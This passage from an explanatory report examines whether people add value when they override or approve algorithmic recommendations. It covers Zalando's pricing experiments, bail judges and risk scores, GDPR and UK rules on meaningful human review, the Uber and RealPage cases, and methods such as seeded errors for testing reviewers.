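Huelden and colleagues ran two experiments of this kind at Zalando, where three of the four authors worked. They published the results as a discussion paper in March 2024, and *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* still cited that version in October 2025.

Zalando's algorithm chooses a discount of 0 to 70 percent for each product in each country. Category managers can only deepen the discount, so every override in these experiments was a price cut. Overrides made up about 7 percent of daily prices and 15 percent of revenue, but only 7 percent of profit. Overridden products therefore earned less than half as much profit per euro of revenue as the rest of the range, though managers may have been discounting products that were already doing poorly.

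To limit the risk to the business, the first experiment covered only overrides that Zalando expected to do badly. The company's forecasting tools predicted the profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price. The researchers ranked the proposed overrides by the difference and kept the bottom half. This left 32,897 products in 12 countries. Counting each product once for every country where it was sold gives 124,923 articles, the unit used in the results.

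The researchers sorted the articles into 5,593 groups of close substitutes and put groups with similar revenue together in sets of 32. Within each set, they blocked the overrides in 16 randomly chosen groups and let them take effect in the other 16. The experiment lasted 15 days, and the category managers didn't know about it. To estimate the effect, the researchers compared how much each group's results had changed from the two weeks before the experiment.

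Blocking the overrides raised the average price by about 36 percent. (The paper reports 30 percent, which is the change in the logarithm of price treated as a percentage.) The number of items sold fell by 65 percent and revenue by 60 percent, but profit rose by 237 percent.

The last figure, a rise of 237 percent, sounds dramatic because the starting profit or loss was small. When the researchers split the sample in half by predicted quality, one half would have made a profit with the overrides in place and the other a loss, so the two partly cancelled out. The percentage is relative to the size of the starting figure, ignoring whether it was a profit or a loss, so a rise of 237 percent could mean going from a profit of €1 to a profit of €3.37, or from a loss of €1 to a profit of €1.37. Either way, the overrides were costing Zalando money, and the 95 percent interval, from 178 to 295 percent,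 is well above zero.

Some of the damage probably came from the managers' habit of proposing one discount for every country. Before the experiment, prices for the same product varied between countries by about the same amount in both groups. After Zalando began blocking overrides in one group, prices varied more in that group than in the other. This confirms that the overrides made prices more uniform, but it doesn't measure how much profit the uniformity cost.

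The experiment also ended before anyone could see what happened to the unsold stock. Zalando sold 65 percent fewer items in the blocked groups, and category managers confirmed in interviews that they sometimes discount products to correct overstocking. If the company later had to clear the unsold items at very low prices, the overrides were less harmful than they appeared over the 15 days.

### Zalando's second experiment

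The second experiment blocked overrides regardless of their predicted quality. It covered about 650,000 products in eight countries, or about five million articles, and lasted 13 days. The researchers assigned articles to the two groups before they knew which ones the managers would override. The usual process of proposal and approval then continued, but in the blocked group even approved discounts did not take effect.

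The table gives the effect of blocking overrides in both experiments, with 95 percent intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Sample | Price | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First experiment: overrides predicted to do badly | +36% | −60.3% (−64 to −57) | +236.5% (+178 to +295) |
| Second experiment: whole range | −0.3% | −3.7% (−8 to +1) | −3.6% (−9 to +2) |
| Second experiment: overridden articles | +15% | −38.1% (−46 to −30) | −12.7% (−29 to +4) |
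| Overridden articles, worse half by prediction | +15% | −20.9% (−28 to −14) | +10.5% (−9 to +30) |
| Overridden articles, better half by prediction | +15% | −51.2% (−62 to −41) | −32.1% (−54 to −11) |

Huelden and colleagues conclude that blocking all overrides reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profit. The loss of revenue is clear only among the overridden articles, where the estimate is 38 percent. Across the whole range, the estimated loss is 3.7 percent, with an interval that includes zero. The two estimates are compatible. If overridden articles bring in about 15 percent of revenue, losing 38 percent of that would reduce Zalando's total revenue by about 5.7 percent, which is well inside the interval for the whole range.

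The overrides may have affected profit even though the experiment found no significant effect. Among the overridden articles, the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 29 percent to a gain of 4 percent. If these articles earn about 7 percent of Zalando's profit, the estimated loss of 12.7 percent would be less than 1 percent of the total, which is too small to detect in an experiment with an interval of 11 percentage points.

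The average also combines two very different groups of overrides. Blocking the better half of the managers' discounts cut Zalando's profit on those articles by roughly 32 percent. Blocking the worse half may have raised profit by about 10 percent or had no effect.

This last result is hard to reconcile with the first experiment, which covered the same part of the ranking and found a large gain. The authors attribute the weaker result to lower statistical power. Lower power can explain why the interval is wide, but not why its upper end is 30 percent when the interval in the first experiment starts at 178 percent. The small starting profit in the first experiment probably explains part of the gap. The managers had also proposed much deeper discounts in that experiment, since blocking them raised prices by 36 percent rather than 15.

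According to the paper, approved overrides covered about 7 percent of articles in the second experiment, but the overridden articles supply only 2.7 million of the 126.5 million daily observations, or about 2 percent. The paper does not explain this difference. If the analysis left out some overrides, the results for those could be different.

### Why the software could pick out the good overrides

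Zalando's own forecasts separated the profitable overrides from the others. This is surprising if managers are valuable because they have information that the software lacks.

Huelden and colleagues think the explanation lies in the limits on the algorithm, but they didn't test this. Zalando caps weekly price changes and total discounts, and the forecast may support a deeper discount than those caps allow. A manager who overrides the algorithm to give that discount is exceeding the caps but still acting in line with the forecast. If this explanation is right, Zalando could obtain some of the same profit by loosening the caps, although it would lose some of its protection against a bad forecast.

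The ranking also shows that the acceptance rate is a poor measure of the value of overrides. About 93 percent of Zalando's algorithmic prices took effect without an override. If the company stopped either the worse half or the better half of the overrides, that share would rise to about 96.5 percent. Stopping the worse half would probably leave profit unchanged or increase it a little, while stopping the better half would reduce profit on those articles by about a third.

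### Other firms that compared people with software

Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* found that overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent at a retailer of replacement car parts. The merchants were overriding decisions about which parts to stock, not what to charge, but the pattern is similar to Zalando's. Overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that past sales are a poor guide to a growing product's future sales, while for a mature product the software has years of data and the merchant has little to add. Banning all overrides would have helped this retailer, but banning them only for mature and declining products would have helped it more.

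*Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes a Chinese pharmacy chain that tested letting shop managers override prices. Headquarters had set all prices using sales data and revenue management tools. In September 2018 it allowed the managers of ten shops to set their own prices, within limits, for 48 over-the-counter medicines. The researchers, Liang, Wang and Li, compared these medicines with similar ones in the same shops that headquarters still priced.

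For two months the managers changed little. They then raised the prices of the more expensive medicines by 5.7 percent on average, and sales of those medicines fell by 7.5 percent. Together these changes would imply a revenue loss of about 2 percent, but the study's estimate is 28.7 percent, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. The managers earned a commission on revenue, so they had no reason to reduce revenue on purpose.

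Wang explains in *Discretionary pricing can lead to reduced revenue* (Gies College of Business, 2024) that managers can see directly how a higher price affects their margin, but not how many customers it will drive away. The losses occurred mainly in shops with inexperienced managers and in shops with few competitors nearby. Experienced managers caused no significant loss.

Wang adds that in most trials, letting managers change prices without constraints "almost always leads to worse outcomes". Zalando's second experiment doesn't contradict her, because its managers could only lower prices and needed a pricing manager to approve each batch.

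In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer varied whether salespeople saw a price recommendation. They worked with an American company that sells aluminium and steel to industrial clients. Its salespeople quote a price for each order. The researchers used each salesperson's past quotes to build a model that predicted what she would normally charge. Over eight business days, the company received more than 2,000 requests for quotes, covering more than 4,000 product lines. For a random selection of these, the salesperson saw the price from her model and could adopt it, adjust her own price or ignore it.

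Profit per line was $10.95, or 11 percent, higher on quotes with a recommendation. The model had less information than the salesperson because it had no access to her conversations with the client. The paper attributes the gain to consistency, since people often price the same order differently from one day to the next, or from morning to afternoon, for no good reason.

The 11 percent is the benefit of showing a recommendation to a salesperson who may ignore it, not the value of her overrides. A simulation in which the company charged the model's price on every quote comes closer to that value. Profit would have been 4.9 percent higher than with the salespeople's own prices. If another model had sent unusual and complex orders to the salespeople and left the rest to the software, the gain would have been 7.8 percent. Like the simulation of full delegation at hotels, these estimates depend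 on a model of demand, and no client received the simulated prices. Subtracting 4.9 from 11 therefore doesn't give the value of the salespeople's freedom to override, because only the 11 percent was measured.

### Judges who override a risk score

Bail decisions in American courts provide a larger test, but the missing outcome is a harder problem there. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and in some courts she sees a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. Her legal task is to release most defendants while limiting misconduct, which means failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime.

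When a judge releases someone against the algorithm's recommendation, the court learns whether he appears for trial, but when she detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether he would have appeared. A retailer could solve this problem by blocking some price overrides at random, but a court can hardly choose at random whom to jail.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used the more or less random assignment of cases to judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because otherwise a strict judge would look skilled merely for releasing fewer people who could misbehave.

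Suppose a judge handles 1,000 defendants and releases 800. At the same release rate, the algorithm would release the 800 with the lowest risk scores. The two agree on 700 releases. The judge also releases 100 people with higher scores and detains 100 whom the algorithm would have released. We can't tell whether her choices were better without knowing how those last 100 people would have behaved if released.

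Other judges' decisions supply the missing information, because cases were assigned at random, so the judges saw similar defendants but released different shares of them. Suppose one judge released 80 percent of the people with these low scores, and 10 percent of those she released committed misconduct. Another judge released 90 percent, and 11 percent of those committed misconduct. If the trend continues, the misconduct rate would be 12 percent if everyone with these scores were released, as the algorithm would do. If 14 percent of all the people released by the first judge in the example, whatever their scores, committed misconduct, her overrides raised the rate by 2 percentage points over the algorithm's 12 percent.

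The method depends on the trend continuing beyond what any judge did. Angelova and colleagues extended the trend in several ways, including one that only sets upper and lower limits for part of the group, and got similar results.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90 and 10 percent figures in the 2025 *Review of Economic Studies* version.

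The skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar scores, so no one could have told the two groups apart by their acceptance rates. They also had similar amounts of experience, although the skilled judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The skilled and unskilled judges seem to have differed in how they used private information. In a survey, the skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the unskilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The unskilled judges also reacted more to dramatic events. After hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk people, and misconduct did not detectably fall.

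Outside pressure can change the acceptance rate without improving decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain, then soon returned to normal. Pretrial misconduct changed little throughout.

These findings come from one city and one risk score, and other research on courts doesn't yet show how widely they apply. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the literature on AI and judging and found only limited evidence on when overrides improve or worsen decisions. They also point out that an algorithm can predict better than judges and still fail to improve their decisions when it only advises them. The comparison of bail judges with the algorithm shows how much the judges worsened outcomes by disagreeing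 with it, but not how they would have decided without a score.

### The errors that nobody overrode

An experiment on overrides can't identify the recommendations that a manager accepted but should have rejected. Suppose two managers each override 70 of 1,000 prices and gain an average of €30 per override. One accepted 5 bad recommendations, and the other accepted 150. If the firm blocks half of each manager's overrides at random, it will find the same average gain of €30 for both.

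Zalando's second experiment has this limit even though it covered the whole range. Where no manager had proposed an override, there was nothing to block, so the algorithm's price took effect in both groups. The comparison can't show how many of the 93 percent of prices that managers left unchanged were mistakes, or what those mistakes cost.

The pharmacy study also counts what managers failed to do, but only relative to the old prices. If headquarters priced a medicine badly and the manager left the price alone, the result is the same as if she had never had the power to change it. In the metals company simulation, an order that both the salesperson and her model priced too low makes neither look worse than the other.

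The problem is most serious in the bail courts. If the judge and the algorithm would both release someone who then fails to appear, the failure counts equally against both and doesn't affect the comparison. If both would detain someone who would have appeared, no record shows the mistake.

These studies can therefore establish whether overriding the software was worthwhile. They provide much less evidence of how carefully people examined the recommendations they accepted. To find out what those acceptances cost, a firm would have to choose a different price and charge it for products whose recommended price nobody had questioned.

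## What do regulators and courts treat as meaningful human review?

Data protection law also has to distinguish careful approval from approval given without thought. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation could avoid the restriction by having an employee approve whatever the software produces, so regulators and courts have had to work out how much the employee must do.

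These rules protect individuals against certain decisions about them, and most prices are not decisions about an individual. The rent for a one-bedroom flat or the price of a coat on a website is usually the same for everyone who looks at it that day. The rules therefore don't oblige landlords, hotels or shops to check most of their prices, but the legal tests can still be used as a standard of comparison.

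There are exceptions at the edges. European regulators have said that a personalised price could have a significant effect if it is high enough to bar someone from a product or service. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, names dynamic pricing as something that may significantly affect people's choices. Its draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), also gives the example of a lettings platform that decides from someone's rental history whether they may lease a flat at all. (ADM stands for automated decision-making.)

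### What the reviewer must be able to do

The 2018 European guidance on Article 22 of the GDPR requires oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of national regulators, wrote the guidance, and the group's successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed it.

Britain has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires organisations to consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and it lets the government specify by regulation what does or doesn't qualify. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, replace a general ban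 with permission subject to safeguards. The ICO published draft guidance on 31 March 2026, and the law firm Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* expected the final version later that year.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. It doesn't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The listed uses include pricing life and health insurance, but not setting rents or pricing hotel rooms or shop goods.

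| | European guidance on Article 22 | ICO draft guidance | Article 14 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | To change the decision | To alter the decision, with discretion | To disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system |
| Competence | Enough to change the decision | Training in the system's logic, limits and risks | Understanding of what the system can and can't do |
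| Information | All the relevant data | The data and factors behind the decision | Whatever is needed to interpret the output |
| Time | No condition | Review before the decision takes effect | No condition |
| Over-reliance | No routine use of results without real influence on them | No separate condition | Awareness of the tendency to rely too much on the system |
| Rate of agreement | No limit | No limit | No limit |

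None of the three specifies how long a review should take. The ICO does address workload in an audit toolkit, where *Human review* recommends giving reviewers a manageable caseload, enough time for each task, and enough independence to influence senior managers. A manager with several hundred rents to approve before half past nine would probably fail this test, even with the authority to reject any of them.

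The ICO wants reviewers to meet its criteria for every decision about a person, and it rejects occasional spot checks because they leave some decisions unchecked. By that standard, the hotel manager who inspects 20 prices every Friday and accepts the rest isn't meaningfully involved, even if her trust in the software is warranted. The law has reason to be stricter than she is because someone wrongly refused a benefit gains nothing from the system's accuracy in other cases, while a hotel can make up for a bad price on one room with good prices on others.

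The same British Act contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". On a literal reading, a decision would not count as entirely automated if an officer could approve or reject it, even if the officer gave it no thought.

### How much weight agreement carries

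The legal texts set no acceptance rate above which review stops being meaningful. Under the European guidance, Article 22 still applies to a decision when someone routinely applies automated results without any actual influence on them. "Routinely" suggests a high acceptance rate, but the deciding condition is the lack of influence.

The ICO addressed agreement more directly in a 2019 post, described in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). If reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. A high rate of agreement is therefore a reason to ask for evidence of those assessments. The organisation has to supply it, and a good record of the assessments can be enough, but a log of clicks on "accept" would not be.

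The ICO's later work on recruitment shows why an overall acceptance rate is a poor guide to how carefully even one person reviews recommendations. For *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO asked employers about software that scores job applicants. Most employers believed they were using the scores only to support their managers' decisions, but the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of weaker candidates. In its case study, the software marks candidates green, amber or red, and a manager reads the green applications but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager makes each one manually.

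Suppose the software marks 20 of 100 applicants green and 80 red. The manager reads the green applications closely and turns down 10 of them, then rejects all 80 red ones at a glance. Her overall rate of agreement with the software is 90 percent, but it is 50 percent for the green applications, which she actually reviewed, and 100 percent for the red ones she only glanced at.

Employers have a reason to describe such review as meaningful, because the British safeguards for solely automated decisions don't apply if a person was meaningfully involved. Those safeguards include informing people about the decision and letting them contest it. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review with the law firm Shoosmiths, warns that the duty to give clear explanations of automated decisions may deter organisations from using their new freedom to automate. Some may prefer to keep a reviewer,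 even if she doesn't have time to review the decisions.

People who challenge an automated decision can ask for a person to reconsider it. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) advises organisations to monitor the results of these reviews, because frequent reversals may indicate a problem with the system. Reversals are weaker evidence about the decisions nobody challenged, because people who complain probably have stronger cases than those who don't, and some people with strong cases never complain.

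### SCHUFA: what happened to people with low scores

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had reached it. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied scores and that the bank made the decision.

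The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter a contract. It reasoned that applicants would otherwise have a gap in their protection, because SCHUFA could refuse to explain the score on the grounds that the bank made the decision, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

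The court relied heavily on a finding by the German court that had referred the case, which was that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. This is close to an acceptance rate, but it covered only low scores, so a large number of easy approvals could not inflate it. The finding was about the score's influence, not whether loan officers were careless. The court did not ask whether anyone at the bank had read the file or whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

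The admissions experiment showed that agreement alone can't prove influence. Inferring influence from agreement is more plausible for SCHUFA, since a bank buys the score for information it lacks. But the ruling doesn't support a general rule that 95 percent agreement means nobody is checking, because the court ruled on who had made the decision and had evidence about the cases in which the score was most likely to matter.

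### Uber: a review team that the court could not assess

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at the reviewers. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers argued that software had made the decisions. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber described the deactivations as final, with no possibility of reactivation.

Uber had won in the district court, which accepted its account of its review process as showing meaningful human intervention. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, the company explained that its software only flagged possible fraud. Uber said a specialised team then investigated the circumstances, using internal protocols and its own experience, and two team members had to agree before an account was deactivated.

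The Amsterdam Court of Appeal concluded that Uber had not proved its team's involvement in deactivating drivers to be much more than symbolic. Nobody at Uber had spoken to the drivers before deactivating them, and WageIndicator's *April 2023* also notes the lack of personal contact. Uber also hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge the team members had. When Uber failed to comply fully with the ruling, a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, as Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records, and another €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance.

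The two courts had much the same account of the review process but disagreed about whether an account was enough to show meaningful human review. The appeal court asked whether the reviewers could have learned anything from information the software didn't have. Requiring two employees to agree adds little if neither hears the driver's side. Neither court based its ruling on how often the team had cleared drivers flagged by the software.

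Related rulings on Uber and its rival Ola did involve prices. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber, Ola found to violate drivers' rights* lists calculating prices among the platform decisions that met the legal test for automated decision-making. These prices affected what individual drivers earned, and the court ordered Uber to explain how it used drivers' personal data in its pay and pricing system. A hotel that charges every guest the same rate on a given night isn't making that kind of decision about individuals.

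### The RealPage settlement

The settlement between the US government and RealPage does regulate price recommendations directly, but under antitrust law. Its purpose is to make competing landlords decide their rents independently. The main terms on acceptance are in the US Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025):

- RealPage may not offer automatic acceptance unless each user individually sets its limits, including the largest increase or decrease in rent.
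- Its software may not prohibit, discourage or impede a user from rejecting or overriding a recommendation.
- RealPage may not require landlords to accept recommendations or offer them incentives to do so.
- It may not reward its own employees for getting landlords to accept.

These terms address several of the pressures described in the government's complaint, such as software that made declining a recommendation slower than accepting it. But landlords may still use the software to record why their managers overrode a price. A landlord can apparently still require its managers to justify every override, as long as the requirement doesn't come from RealPage.

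The settlement doesn't require anyone to look at a price. A landlord could set limits so wide that nearly every recommendation took effect automatically and still have made the independent choice the settlement requires. The settlement also doesn't limit how often landlords may accept recommendations. The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the ban on incentives as a way to promote independent decisions, and a landlord can independently decide to accept the software's recommendations every day.

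Acceptance rates from before and after the settlement will be hard to compare. A drop could mean that managers had been accepting some recommendations to avoid the trouble of declining them. But RealPage must also stop using most nonpublic data from competitors to calculate its recommendations, so the recommendations will change. Managers might then reject more of them because they are worse, or accept more because they fit the building better.

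A federal judge in North Carolina approved the government's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). Earlier that month the government had defended it against a group that favours stricter enforcement (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). The terms last seven years, though the government can end them after four, and a monitor will check RealPage's compliance for at least the first three. The deal doesn't end North Carolina's own case, WSOC-TV reported. In July the government proposed a separate settlement with Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 flats. That settlement would require the landlord to cooperate in the claims against the remaining defendants, according to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026).

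### Can a rule make people good reviewers?

The researcher Ben Green doubts that legal conditions like those in the table can work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that they assume, without empirical support, that people can catch an algorithm's errors. Experiments have repeatedly found that people follow bad advice, override good advice and struggle to judge which is which. Telling them to use discretion or warning them about over-reliance doesn't give them that ability.

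Green's larger objection is that policies requiring human review can do harm. A reviewer who can't correct a flawed system still makes it look safe enough to adopt. When the system fails, the agency can blame her for not intervening, even though the agency chose the software and the vendor built it. RealPage used a similar defence when it cited rejected recommendations as evidence that landlords made their own decisions.

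The reply is that Green's evidence mostly concerns badly designed review, which organisations can improve by testing reviewers and changing their working conditions. Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute are similarly hopeful. Some child welfare workers resisted wrong risk scores, and a minority of bail judges did better than the algorithm, which suggests that reviewers can succeed, at least when they have information the model lacks.

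But the bail study also supports Green. Its judges had full authority to reject a recommendation, professional training and access to the case file, so they met most of the conditions in the legal texts. Most of them still chose their overrides no better than chance. An organisation that fully followed the ICO's draft guidance could have reviewers like these, and would find out only by testing whether their decisions were right.

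Green accepts that testing matters. He proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using it and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review that justification. He and his critics therefore disagree more about who must prove that review works, and when, than about whether it can work. His demand for proof in advance is strongest where mistakes, such as a wrongful detention, are hard to reverse. It is weaker for shop pricing, because a shop can test the software on a few hundred coats and change a bad price the next morning.

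## Which measures say more than the acceptance rate?

A firm can test whether its reviewers catch bad recommendations by deliberately giving them some. It can also learn a good deal from its ordinary records, which cost less to collect but are easier to misread.

### Planting errors

A seeded error is a deliberately wrong recommendation that a firm places among the real ones. The precedent is airport security, where software adds images of guns, knives or bombs to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. The screener then gets a message that the threat was fictional.

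A landlord could do the same with rents. Suppose the software recommends $2,000 for a one-bedroom flat. A testing program changes this to $1,700, adjusts the forecasts on the screen to match, and puts the false recommendation in the manager's morning list. If she accepts it, the program blocks the price before any tenant sees it and restores the $2,000. If she overrides it, the program records a catch and prompts her to price the flat again from the real recommendation, because the false one may have influenced her price.

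If the careful manager catches 40 of 50 seeded errors, her estimated detection rate is 80 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 67 to 89 percent. Catching 160 of 200 would narrow the interval to between 74 and 85 percent. The random manager would catch about 3 of 50, which gives an interval from 2 to 16 percent. Even the 50-error test would therefore distinguish the two managers, who both accepted 94.1 percent of recommendations.

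The firm also needs the false override rate, since a manager who rejected everything would catch every seeded error. To measure it, the firm includes real recommendations that someone else has checked and found sound, and counts how many she overrides. If she overrides 4 of 200, her rate is 2 percent, with a confidence interval from 0.8 to 5 percent.

With both rates, the firm can roughly estimate from the acceptance rate how often the software is wrong. Even if the careful manager's detection rate is exactly 80 percent, the estimate could be anywhere from about 1 to 6 percent, given this interval for her false override rate.

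The detection rate depends on which errors the firm plants. If they are all absurd prices, such as $23 million for a textbook, every manager will score well. A better test includes moderate errors, slow drifts and recommendations to leave a price alone when it should change, and reports the detection rate for each kind. It should also imitate faults the software has had, such as a booking feed that counts cancelled reservations as sales. If the manager's screen uses the same feed, the firm should fix the screen before holding her responsible for missing these errors.

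It is harder to test whether a manager uses private information, because a hotel can't create a real disruption, such as its chef's absence, just for an experiment. But it can withhold from the software a fact that the manager knows. For example, it could delete a local festival from the software's calendar and see whether she raises the recommended price for that weekend.

Seeded errors can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. If one recommendation in ten is wrong during the test, when normally one in a hundred is, the manager will become more suspicious and the test will overstate her usual detection rate. One seeded error per working day is less conspicuous, but a test with 50 errors takes ten weeks. If she knows that tests happen, she may also review more carefully, and the measured rate then holds only as long as the firm keeps testing.

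Some of the seeded false recommendations should go through the whole process, including automatic acceptance. If 30 of 50 fall within the limits for automatic acceptance and the manager catches 16 of the 20 that reach her, her detection rate is 80 percent, but the process as a whole stops only 32 percent.

Tests like this can show whether a new screen helps people find errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, adding written explanations to the AI's advice raised the share of correct responses by 2 to 4 percentage points. But participants overrode 37.7 percent of the wrong advice when it came with explanations and 40 percent when it didn't, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

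### Asking for a price first

To separate agreement from influence, a firm can take a small random sample of cases and hide the recommendation until the manager has entered her own price.

This resembles the way psychologists study advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures from such research. The "switch fraction" is how often people change their first answer to adopt the advice. The "weight of advice" suits prices better because it measures how far they move:

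weight of advice = (final price − initial price) / (recommended price − initial price)

Suppose a manager would charge $100 for a room, the software recommends $120, and she settles on $115. The weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75. It would be 0 if she had kept $100 and 1 if she had chosen $120. A value above 1 means she went past the recommendation, and a negative value means she moved away from it.

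Her final price is about 4 percent below the recommendation, so it would count as a rejection under a 1 percent tolerance, even though the software moved it by $15. If she had entered $120 before seeing the recommendation, the weight of advice would be undefined because its denominator would be zero. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also warns that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first decision already matches the advice. A firm should therefore report separately how often the first price already matched the recommendation.

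The weight of advice can also mislead when the manager's first price is close to the recommendation. If her first price is $119, the recommendation is $120 and she ends up at $122, the weight of advice is 3, though she has moved the price by only $3. Excluding cases with very small gaps avoids this problem. Averages can also hide how managers behave. An average of 0.5 could come from managers who always move halfway to the recommendation or from managers who copy half of the recommendations and ignore the rest.

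Asking a manager for her own price before showing her the recommendation may change her decision, because once she has committed to $100 she may be reluctant to abandon it. A study by Fogliato and colleagues, as described by Guo and colleagues, gives some reassurance. People predicted whether defendants would be rearrested, some making their own prediction before seeing the model's and others seeing the model's from the start. Accuracy did not clearly differ between the two groups. But the participants were recruited online, and a manager who has to defend her prices to a boss may behave differently.

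A manager who has used the software for years may also base her first price on past recommendations. The weight of advice will then understate the software's influence, because some of that influence is already in her first price.

### Changing what the reviewer sees

A firm can measure the influence of its recommendations without asking for a first price if it varies them randomly. Lee and colleagues did this with scores in the college admissions experiment to learn whether a higher score would improve the same applicant's chances. Giving some applicants scores from a model known to be worse would have been unethical, so they trained one model on a single year of past admissions and another on two years. Neither was clearly the better choice for any applicant.

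The measure, called algorithmic sensitivity, is the difference in admission rates between applicants whose officers saw the higher of the two scores and applicants whose officers saw the lower. Across all applicants, the two scores differed by an average of about 1.5 points on the ten-point scale. The effect on admissions was small and didn't consistently grow when the scores were further apart.

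This small effect has at least two explanations. The officers may have given the scores little weight, or they may have used them but treated a difference of a point or two as unimportant. The experiment can't distinguish between them, and Lee and colleagues note that it doesn't show that the officers provided the oversight that policies on human review assume. An officer who never looked at the score would produce the same result as one who examined it and set it aside.

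A landlord could run this test whenever it has two defensible versions of its pricing model. Suppose one version recommends $2,000 for a group of flats and the other $2,060, and the landlord randomly chooses which one the manager sees for each flat. If the final rents average $45 more where she saw the higher recommendation, then the rents reflect 75 percent of the $60 difference between the recommendations. The test doesn't show whether she was right to follow the higher recommendation.

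Sometimes a fault creates a similar test by accident, with one version known to be wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines such a fault at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County in the United States. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a hotline worker decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, the workers have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. For the highest-risk cases, the software labels an investigation as mandatory, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline one.

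For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the software calculated some scores from incorrect data. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared the workers' decisions with both versions. Most errors were small, but some were large enough to add or remove the mandatory label.

Among cases with a displayed score from 11 to 15, the workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and about 30 percent of the others. Many of these decisions seem to have been sound, because more than half of the investigated cases with too low a score led to services for the family, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated cases. This comparison leaves out the families who weren't investigated, so it can't show how many of them needed help.

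The workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57 percent of the cases that the software had wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 66 percent of all cases with that label. If declining to investigate counts as an override, they overrode 43 percent of the wrong labels and less than 34 percent of the correct ones, which is not much better than chance. Some overrides of correct labels may have been reasonable, since the workers also had to consider what the caller had said and whether someone had recently investigated the family.

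The workers did respond to the tool. Among cases that would have deserved the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58 percent before the tool arrived to 71 percent afterwards. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers still had the original call and direct access to the county's records, which contained the correct information. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. A pricing manager is in a similar position if she can see the booking system herself and not just the software's summary of it.

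A firm can study faults that arise in its pricing software in the same way. After repairing a data feed, it can recalculate the affected recommendations and compare how often managers accepted the wrong ones with how often they accepted the others. This takes little work if the firm has kept its price log and the data behind it. Unlike seeded errors, however, these errors may already have reached customers.

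### Whether the reviewer followed the right recommendations

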